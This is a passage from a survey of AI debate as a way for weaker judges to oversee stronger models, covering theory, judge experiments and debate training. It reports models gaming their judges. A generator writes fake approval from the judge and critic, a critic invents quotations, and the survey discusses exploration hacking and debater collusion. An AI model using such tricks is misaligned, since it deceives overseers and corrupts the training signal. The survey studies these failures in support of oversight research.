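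A debater can also build these arguments without knowing where the flaw is. It picks a sub-claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It then argues that the sub-claim supports the answer, and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, the debater will have many false but plausible sub-claims to build on.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that earlier hopes for debate were too optimistic. When debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough power to verify. This excludes much of what experts know. An expert with long experience may be justified in being 90% confident in an answer, even without a step-by-step argument that a layperson could check.

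### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) avoids obfuscation by making the generator write out every step of its argument. The critic names one step that it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest critic can find an error by working through the text, because every claim is spelled out.

The method is efficient for both the honest debater and the judge. If solving a problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs only slightly more, about T log T. For calculations with a definite answer at each step, the number of human judgements stays the same however large T is. These limits hold even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

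Some steps depend on opinions that vary from person to person. In one of the paper's examples, the generator reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes a study as badly flawed. It estimates that three quarters of people would agree. If the critic challenges this estimate, the judge asks a sample of people, and the generator wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

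Small errors in these estimates must not change the result much. If every estimate is off by at most ε, the probability of a final "yes" must change by less than Kε, where K is a fixed number. The average answer in a survey meets this condition, but whether an odd number of people answered yes does not, because one changed answer reverses the result. The number of human judgements needed grows with K², so the method saves little effort on calculations that are very sensitive to small errors.

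Even at its best, doubly-efficient debate saves human effort, but the model must still write out a complete chain of reasoning that people could check with enough time, and it may not have one. For a large change to a program, it would have to document why every part works.

### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) go back to following one branch of the argument, but no longer require the critic to find the flaw. The generator, which they call the prover, splits its claim into sub-claims. The critic becomes an estimator and gives the probability that each one is true. The generator then picks a sub-claim to pursue and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. The two repeat this until they reach a sub-claim that a person can judge.

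The generator gains if it names the direction of the estimate's error correctly and loses if it names the wrong one, and the amount depends on the size of the error. In the last round, the error is the difference between the estimate and the human judgement. In earlier rounds, it is the difference between the estimate and the result implied by the estimator's own probabilities for the next set of sub-claims. The stakes rise each round, so an honest generator that exposes an error late in the debate can recover its earlier losses.

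Suppose a false claim has 100 parts, one of which is false, and neither side can identify it. The estimator gives every part a 99% chance of being true. The generator then picks a part at random and challenges the estimate as too low, and a person judges that part. The generator gains 0.01 if the part is true, which happens in 99 cases out of 100, and loses 0.99 if it is false. Its average gain is zero, so it no longer benefits from hiding the flaw.

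The estimator can use the same tactic against a true claim. If all 100 parts are needed, it can say that exactly one is false, with each part equally likely to be the false one. The whole claim would then be false, but each estimate is off by only 0.01, so the honest generator has no large error to expose.

The protocol therefore works only for arguments that don't depend on every detail. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. The value of ρ can vary widely for an argument based on 99 studies of a drug:

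| Condition for the conclusion | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All 99 studies must be sound | 1 of 99 | 99 |
| Most studies must support the drug, and 50 do | 1 of 50 | 50 |
| Most studies must support the drug, and 66 do | 17 of 66 | 3.9 |

### What the theorems establish

For an argument with d levels of sub-claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that:

- An honest generator that can answer every sub-claim correctly, and whose argument is stable, earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
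- For any generator, some estimator can hold its average earnings to roughly 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions it answers correctly. If the number of sub-claims at each step is small, this estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the generator.

The limit on the generator's reward applies even when its argument is unstable. A true argument can lose if it is unstable, so instability makes the protocol less useful, but it does not give the generator an incentive to answer falsely.

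These guarantees hold on average, so the generator may still win some debates with a wrong answer. The estimator in the proof can also be enormous, because its size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each step. That factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so the bound is useless for an argument that relies on 99 studies in one step.

The proof constructs the estimator using a procedure that needs the true answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not how to train one. The equilibrium theorem also assumes that the generator commits to a strategy and the estimator then finds the best reply (a Stackelberg equilibrium). The first preprint defined stability incorrectly, which undermined its main theorem, and a July 2026 version corrects the definition.

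Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, remove several of these limits for the same class of problems. Their generator labels each sub-claim true or false. The critic calculates ρ from the structure of the argument, and the generator loses immediately if ρ exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise the critic picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, so it doesn't have to identify the false ones. Suppose the generator labels 66 of 99 studies as supporting a conclusion when fewer than half do. At least 17 of those 66 labels must be wrong, so the chance that a random pick from the 66 finds a wrong one is at least 17/66, or about 26%.

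Under these rules, honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. Catching a false answer takes about ρ^d debates on average, where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 64 debates, whereas the full tree of claims about 99 studies at each level would have 970,299 endpoints.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgement only as a black box to query. Long arguments in which every step is essential therefore still take a lot of work to check. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write these arguments as proofs in Lean.

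### A test with small models

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained language models on prover-estimator debate. The two roles, generator and estimator, began as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, and were trained separately. They debated answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages, and larger models judged the final sub-claims. Training ran for up to 100 iterations. The estimator was trained in every iteration to match the judges' verdicts, and the generator was trained in every fifth iteration with GRPO.

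Guan and Hou report that the models fell into degenerate or uninformative strategies, but their measurements suggest that the models learned very little. The generator hardly moved from its starting version, as measured by KL divergence, and its average reward stayed mostly negative. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% without a clear upward trend. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims had little connection to the claims they were meant to support, and the estimates were all close to 50%.

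The experiment is weak evidence against the theory. The guarantee for honest generators applies only if the generator can split a claim into relevant parts and answer them correctly, which these models could not do. The debates were also shallow, the smallest generator received at most 20 rounds of training, and Guan and Hou did not test for obfuscated arguments. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based training, and deny that small scale alone explains it. Results from three small models can't settle the cause, but they show that a game with a good equilibrium may give models too noisy a signal to learn from. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports more successful training on mathematics, so the difficulty does not extend to every form of debate.

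### What a safety case would need

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else would have to be true before a developer could rely on debate. A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system will be safe where its developer plans to use it. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back a research paper after a fixed period, such as 12 hours. The developers then reset the datacentre.

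Their argument makes four claims:

1. Training has come close to a global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

Theorems about debate mainly support the second claim, and even that support has gaps. Random mistakes by human judges should average out over training, but shared biases would lead them to reward the same false answers repeatedly. A debater could also use a word in different senses in different branches of the argument. People who judge only the final sub-claims might miss the switch, even if the debaters followed every branch. Cross-examination, in which a debater questions separate copies of its opponent, can expose such inconsistencies, but prover-estimator debate does not include it.

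Even if a good equilibrium exists, ordinary training may converge to a worse one or take too long to reach the good one. Efficient methods exist for games small enough to write out as a table, but Buhl and colleagues consider this only weak evidence about language models.

A capable model might also prevent convergence deliberately by never trying certain successful strategies, so that training can't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. To look for it, they suggest freezing the generator and continuing to train its opponent. If the generator's reward barely falls, that is evidence against exploration hacking. They know of no method that guarantees enough exploration, and describe this as a major gap. They conclude that the whole argument is not strong with current techniques.

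*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in established safety-critical industries. Those industries use a safety case to guide decisions about hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment researchers have mostly used it to justify a system after development.

The claim about harm also depends on the setting. If the agent takes 1,000 actions before the next reset and 0.1% of them are bad, developers should expect one bad action. That may be acceptable if sabotage would take dozens of bad actions and separate runs can't coordinate, but not if a single action could cause a catastrophe, because continued training corrects an error only after it has happened.

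## Does a debate help a weaker judge decide?

The theorems about debate assume a judge who rules correctly on the last disputed step. Researchers have studied how real judges do by having models debate without updating any weights, so that they test only the judge's verdict. Debates have clearly helped judges who lacked information that the debaters had. The benefit is smaller when the judge has the same information as the debaters, and it depends heavily on which models take part.

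### Consultancy as the comparison

A judge might do better after a debate simply because it has heard from a stronger model. Researchers therefore compare debate with consultancy, in which one model, the consultant, argues for an answer unopposed. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced this comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The judge chooses between two answers and can question the consultant. The consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always agrees with the consultant is right half the time.

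Consultancy represents a bad case of RLHF, in which annotators can't tell a true answer from a convincing false one, so training teaches the model to sound right. But a consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time, which an ordinary chatbot does not do, so consultancy is an easy baseline to beat. Many experiments also report how well the judge does alone. Some use open consultancy, in which the consultant defends the answer it would choose itself.

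### Debates about a text the judge can't read

Michael and colleagues gave debaters an advantage over the judge by letting them read a science-fiction story. The judge saw only a question about the story, two possible answers, the arguments and short quotations that software had verified as genuine. People filled all the roles, and most of them came from New York University's debating team. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and debates were about a third shorter than consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges did equally well with debate and consultancy.

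Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better arguments out of language models. Their debaters wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive one. The judge's accuracy on the same kind of question was:

| Judge | Alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
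| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, because persuasive skill helped the side with the right answer more than the other side. More persuasive consultants made it less accurate.

In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael points out that the model judge accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. If the consultant argues for right and wrong answers equally often, a judge that accepts, for example, 94% of the right ones and 86% of the wrong ones is correct only 54% of the time. Some of debate's lead over consultancy is therefore due to the judge accepting the consultant's answers too readily.

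Withholding the text from the judge also favours debate, because every quotation gives the judge a fact it didn't have. When the judge can already read the whole program or proof, quotations add no new facts, and the difficulty is in understanding what it reads.

### When the judge sees everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and mostly weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate helped when the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, though giving the judge the article would have helped more. On mathematics, science and logic questions, where the judge saw the same material as the debaters, debate helped slightly or not at all. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judge models have been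 trained much more on answering questions than on weighing arguments.

Debate had a clearer benefit when the stronger model chose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, the judge was as likely to accept a wrong choice as a right one. When an opponent argued for the other answer, the judge accepted slightly fewer right choices but far fewer wrong ones. Rewards based on such debates should therefore reinforce fewer of a model's mistakes.

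Debate can also help a judge less than separate advice from each model. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, collected 620 hard exam questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. After a debate, small judge models were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as guessing between the two answers. The judges were right 57.0% of the time after reading each model's arguments separately, and 62.1% when the two models worked together and could change their answers.

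However, the judge contributed little to that last figure. The models agreed on an answer in at least 96% of cases, and the judge almost always adopted it. Believing the better model of each pair would have given 64.6%. Jiang and colleagues also assume that both models follow the instruction to look for the truth, and a developer who could count on that would need a judge less.

### A critic that may agree

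In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) drop the rule that debaters must take opposite sides. The generator writes a solution to a programming problem or to an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, which requires working out a rule from pairs of coloured grids. The critic reads the solution and decides whether to agree with it. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model reads the problem, the solution and all the arguments, then judges whether the solution is right. The paper compares this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic.

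Accuracy would flatter a judge that accepts everything, because most of the solutions are right. Elasky and colleagues therefore use macro-F1. For right solutions, precision is the share of accepted solutions that are right, and recall is the share of right solutions that the judge accepts. These combine into one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A second F1 score measures how well the judge identifies wrong solutions, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 60.8% of solutions are right and the judge accepts every solution, its accuracy is 60.8%. Its F1 is 0.756 for right solutions but 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.378.

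The table's macro-F1 scores come from a companion post, *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026). The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some of its own checking.

| Debater / judge | Task | Macro-F1: consultancy | Macro-F1: debate | Judge checks: consultancy | Judge checks: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.692 | 0.833 | 99% | 98% |
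| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | 0.766 | 0.906 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.777 | 0.791 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.741 | 0.739 | 67% | 53% |

Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing was 7 points. In the three successful pairings, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected about as many right ones as before. Accepting fewer wrong solutions is the more useful improvement for training, because rewarding a wrong solution reinforces the mistake.

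In a comment on the post, Julian Michael objects that macro-F1 favours a judge with more balanced verdicts, even if those verdicts are random. Elasky and colleagues reply that this could account for only about one point of the 14-point gain in the larger Qwen pairing. The benefit of debate is smaller but still present in plain accuracy, with gains of 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three successful pairings and at most 1.3 in the others.

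Michael also argues that because the critic is free to agree, this is a form of assisted grading. The experiment does not test whether the judge could cope with a critic trying to mislead it.

### Why the critic sometimes made no difference

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps under two conditions. One is that the critic must classify solutions better than a judge who sees only the solution. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pairing, it was less than one point better. Every debater checked solutions better than it wrote them, but this advantage alone was not enough.

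The other condition is that the judge checks the criticism instead of repeating it. The gpt-oss judge did some checking in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 31% after seeing a critic's argument.

This explanation is only a plausible hypothesis, because there were just five pairings. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the results can't show whether each one matters separately. Those pairings also involved less capable models, and general ability might explain the difference.

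Further results in the post cast doubt on how much the judges checked. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics make more mistakes on hard questions, which probably explains part of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges mostly accept the critic's opinion without checking it. If so, the gain comes from deferring to a better classifier, and the judge gives little protection against a bad one.

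The post also includes three pairings on mathematics problems, which show that debate can beat consultancy without helping the judge. With the gpt-oss models, the judge scored 0.746 after debate and 0.682 after consultancy, but 0.750 when it read the solution with no further arguments, so consultancy made the judge worse and debate made little difference.

Rebuttals added nothing measurable in the code and puzzle experiments. The critic's opening statement produced the whole gain, so a single independent criticism would have helped the judge just as much with less computation.

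### People and models as judges

Training needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so models usually judge instead. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) examine whether debate helps both human and model judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement from a pair, with three turns each. The judges chose between the statements before reading the debate and again afterwards.

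The human experiments involved 507 people without expertise in the subjects, and about half of them started with a false general belief about theirs. The models in this table received no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
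| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gains for people and GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, as was Gemma's loss. Among people who heard a consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The case for debate over consultancy is weaker than these changes suggest. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The percentages are based on 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so the nine-point difference in final accuracy is only slightly larger than its standard error. However, the earlier *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also reports that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after debate than after consultancy, whether they began with mainstream or sceptical views.

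The paper's title is too broad a claim about models. Most of them could already answer the questions and scored far higher than the people. Carro and colleagues also told models to start from a true or false general belief, to make them more like the human judges. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%, but had little effect on the other three proprietary models. The researchers told the models both to keep their assigned outlook and to change their minds for good reasons, so these results may partly measure how models handle conflicting instructions.

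A model may therefore be a better judge than a person on facts it already knows. The experiment provides much less evidence about questions that neither can answer, which are the ones debate is meant for. But it does show that a debate can help people while leaving a model's verdicts unchanged or making them worse. A developer who replaces people with a model can't rely on results from human judges, and would need to test that model with and without the debate.

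### Several judges instead of one

Carro and colleagues also combined judges' answers. When people's answers were combined by majority vote, group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. In a separate condition, small groups discussed the debate after reading it, but their accuracy stayed at about 62%. Discussion with two language models did not significantly help people either.

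Panels of model judges gained less. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to start from different beliefs, raised their accuracy from 50.5% to 53.8% with a majority vote, but the change was not significant. Requiring them to agree lowered accuracy during the discussion from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of three copies that did not have to agree, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it just 18% of the time.

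Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models. These judges also had different personas, so the experiment can't show which kind of variety helped. Going from three judges to seven made no reliable difference.

Many papers use "multi-agent debate" to mean a different procedure, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote, with no judge to persuade. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) found that most of the benefit comes from the vote. Across seven benchmarks, one copy of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1%, five copies that discussed and voted reached at most 73.8%, and five that voted without discussion reached 76.9%. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that discussion helps if models can criticise what they read, but that the gains soon shrink as their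 answers become more alike. These results are little evidence on whether two opponents can inform a weaker judge.

### Choosing the best of many arguments

Training would push debaters towards whatever wins, a pressure that ordinary prompted debates lack. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated this pressure by selecting from many samples. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each criticism. A weaker model then estimated the probability that the solution was right. To optimise the generator, the group drew a number of solutions, for example ten, and kept the one with the highest probability. To optimise the critic, it kept the criticism that lowered the probability most. The main measure was how often the selected solution was right, because training would aim to improve the generator's answers.

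Adding a role and optimising it had very different effects:

- With no critic, selecting the judge's favourite solution raised accuracy by 20 points on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. On programming problems accuracy fell while the judge's scores rose, which is reward hacking.
- Adding a critic corrected this on the programming problems. Optimising the critic made no clear difference.
- Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on proofs in Lean. Optimising the rebuttal made almost no difference either.

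Extra thinking time for the generator did not explain the gains on programming problems and puzzles. A follow-up analysis posted with the study found that averaging the judge's scores over several criticisms helped a lot, but picking the most damaging criticism usually added little. The critic may therefore be useful mainly as a source of independent opinions.

In one example, a stronger criticism led the judge to reject a faulty program, even though the criticism itself contained an error. The program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point on a star-shaped network. A weaker criticism found no case where the formula fails, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. The stronger one tried a centre with two neighbours, where the formula gives 6, and asserted that the answer should be 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The critic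 was right that the formula fails in this case, but the correct answer is 5, because reaching the first neighbour takes one step and reaching the other takes four more on average.

The main experiments used only 28 questions, too few to rule out a small benefit from optimising the critic. The debaters also could not reason privately, so critics sometimes listed several false objections before reaching a real flaw. Selection works on each question separately, whereas training could teach a debater a trick that fools the judge on all of them.

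## Training the debaters

Researchers have also trained debaters directly. When a researcher at Anthropic tried this in 2023, the judge's accuracy did not rise significantly. Later attempts have gone better, but the debaters have learned to exploit their judges.

### Learning to quote the evidence

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on questions about stories that the judge could not read. Each debater defended an assigned answer in two speeches and could quote the story. The debaters were copies of Llama-3-8B that were first trained to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, because the ordinary version agreed with an unopposed consultant 72% of the time.

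Self-play then used a modified form of DPO. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches for the same side and played both debates to the end. Ordinary DPO would record only which speech did better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference in the judge's final confidence:

target preference for the first speech = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−7 × difference in confidence)]

If the judge is 70% confident in that side after the first speech and 60% after the second, the target is 67%. A small difference, which may be due to chance, therefore has little effect on training.

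The debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy on 433 new questions rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants trained in the same way also became more convincing, but they did not make the judge more accurate.

After training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. Consultants quoted less, and 98% of the quotations in their second speeches were repeated from their first. The debaters' success also transferred much more reliably than the consultants' to GPT-4o, a judge not used in training. This suggests that the consultants were learning the weaknesses of the judge they trained with.

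Answering the opponent's points seems to have mattered little. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right 68% of the time after reading one consultant's speeches, 75% after reading speeches by two consultants who never saw each other's arguments, and 77% after reading a debate. Debates with a single speech per side, where neither side could reply, worked as well as longer ones. Most of the benefit came from seeing evidence for both answers. The debaters were also assigned their answers, so the experiment could not show whether debate training makes a model answer questions better.

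### A generator, a critic and a weaker judge

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Their policy, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both generator and critic with the same weights. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed, as it might if a developer used an older model to judge a newer one. The judge can solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The policy starts slightly below that level and soon passes it.

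The problems come from competition mathematics, and each debate has four steps:

1. The generator reasons privately, then writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a critique. Depending on the run, it loses reward for exceeding 50, 100 or 150 words.
3. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times.
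4. The generator's reward r is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r.

If the generator wins six of the eight votes, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. These rewards don't depend on the known answers to the problems, which the researchers use only to measure how accurate the generator and the judge are.

Debate was compared with two simpler forms of training. In the baseline, a form of RLAIF, the judge reads the solution without a critique. In RLVR, a program checks the final answer against the correct answer, which gives a rough upper limit on what training with a judge could achieve.

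### A higher peak, and one that lasts

Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at these levels:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Known answers (RLVR) | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 45% of the gap between the baseline and RLVR:

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 = 0.45

That percentage is uncertain, since the published margins of error imply a lead over the baseline of anywhere from about 0.7 to 3.5 points. The range should be wider still, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The RLVR figure comes from a single run, while the baseline figure combines three runs and the debate figure combines four.

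After its peak, the baseline's accuracy fell as training continued, while its reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak. This difference matters more than the peaks themselves, because a developer who needs a judge for lack of known answers can't see when accuracy peaks, and a rising reward would be a reason to keep training. For that developer, a method whose accuracy stays near its peak is safer than one whose training has to be stopped at the right moment.

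To track the judge, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FN are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and TN and FP are the numbers of wrong answers that it rejects and accepts. Suppose a generator gets 70 of 100 problems right throughout training but becomes more persuasive:

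| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 65 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 15 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Generator's average reward | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 71% |
| Judge's MCC | 0.49 | 0.15 |

The generator's reward rises by 0.15 although its mathematics has not improved. The judge's accuracy drops by only nine points because most answers are right, but its MCC falls so low that its verdicts are almost useless. In the DeepMind experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer with debate.

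Part of the difference could come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the generator. Both changes would delay reward hacking even if the critic had no effect. A baseline with the same low learning rate would help separate the two explanations. The generators' behaviour is better evidence that the critic helped, because they learned different habits under the two kinds of training.

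### How the baseline fooled its judge

Without a critic, the generator learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or an opponent, saying that the solution was correct. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also wrote that problems were flawed and covered gaps in its reasoning with confident language. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

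In one example, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 was typed before lunch, and the task is to find how many orders are possible for the letters typed after lunch. The generator assumed that letter 9 would always arrive after lunch and be typed first, so only which of letters 1 to 7 remained could vary, giving 2⁷ = 128 orders.

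In fact, letter 9 may already have been typed, or it may arrive after some of the other letters have been typed. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of k + 1 places in the order or be absent, so there are k + 2 possibilities. Summing over every possible set of remaining letters gives 704. The generator ended its solution with imagined approval from its opponent and the judge, including "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob is the critic's name in the prompts). The judge repeated the faulty reasoning and accepted 128.

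Tricks that fool the judge spread easily from one problem to another. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the RLVR model's reward improved faster on those problems but less on new ones, while the baseline's reward showed a much smaller gap between the two. A way of fooling the judge can work on nearly all problems, whereas a mathematical technique helps with only some. A model could therefore learn a trick from a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool, then try it on every problem.

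With a critic present, the generator did not develop these habits, though late in training it still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed. In another example, the generator had to minimise an expression and relied on a value that no real numbers can produce. The critic explained the mistake in under 100 words, and the judge checked it and rejected the answer. The critic also invented objections. When it claimed that a correct solution contradicted itself, the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the claim.

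### A test for going in circles

A steady win rate in self-play does not show whether the players are still improving, have stopped learning, or are cycling through the same strategies like the rock-paper-scissors learner. The DeepMind researchers therefore had each version of the generator debate critics from 5% of the training run earlier and 5% later.

Later generators won more often against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against the same generator until about 25%. Neither side improved consistently after that, and accuracy levelled off at about the same time. If the players had been cycling slowly, newer ones would have kept beating slightly older opponents. The test could have missed a cycle short enough to finish within the 5% interval.

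### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

The judge in the main experiment could solve many of the problems without help. To make it depend more on the debaters, the researchers turned off its reasoning and limited its responses to fewer than 50 words. They also added a version in which the generator replies to the critique before the judge votes.

The weakened judge's verdicts got worse fastest without a critic, more slowly with one, and most slowly when the generator could also reply. Accuracy was lowest without a critic and highest with a reply, when it almost matched the accuracy of ordinary debate under the standard judge. The reply had not helped in early tests with the standard judge, probably because that judge was already reliable without it.

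With the weak judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It made up quotations from the generator and falsely accused it of misreading the problem. The generator used its extra turn to reply with capital letters and accusations. The judge still focused more on the mathematics than it did without a reply, and the generator's original solutions improved. The researchers call this a tentative sign that further turns help.

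### Instructions to mislead

In another test, the generator was prompted to give a convincing wrong answer. At first it did so clumsily, in one case writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see it. As training continued, it learned to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy reached about the same peak as with the ordinary prompt.

Accuracy also recovered without a critic, so the recovery cannot be attributed specifically to debate. Most wrong answers lost votes from the start, and the easiest way to earn more votes was to solve the problem. Debate did maintain the recovered accuracy better than the baseline. With the weak judge, the researchers also instructed the critic to argue for the wrong verdict. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge often accepted its claims, but the generator still improved.

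The test is mild, because the model's only reason to mislead anyone was a prompt that conflicted with its reward. A model with its own reason to fool the judge might keep trying, or the two debaters might collude. In a blog post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers acknowledge that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try to win. They hope to start with a model that does not yet collude and train it before it learns to.

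### A critic that attacks every answer

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with a less reassuring result about the judge. They trained copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B on the harder problems in MATH, a standard set of competition questions. The judge was either Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, or another copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B. In one version, the generator wrote a solution and the critic criticized it. A longer version added a reply from the generator and a second turn for the critic.

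The generator's accuracy rose in every run. With the small judge, debate produced better answers than training without a critic but worse ones than RLVR, as the researchers had expected. With the larger judge, the methods did about equally well, probably because that judge could already recognise almost every correct answer.

The critic learned to condemn every solution, even correct ones, in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version, it often agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in the final speech, when the generator could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the small judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers. The larger judge changed in the same way, but more slowly.

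Answers improved while the judge got worse. This is possible because training compares each solution with others to the same problem, so the judge only needs to accept right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose that half of a group's solutions are right, and that the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.7, and right answers get 0.2 more than that on average. If an aggressive critic reduces the two rates to 20% and 5%, the average falls to 0.125 and right answers get 0.075 more than that, so the training signal is weaker but still favors right answers.

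These results need to be replicated. The published curves come from one random seed, and Wells and colleagues spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the version without a critic. They also did not compare the trained critic with a fixed one.

### Why the judges fared differently

The two experiments differ in several ways at once:

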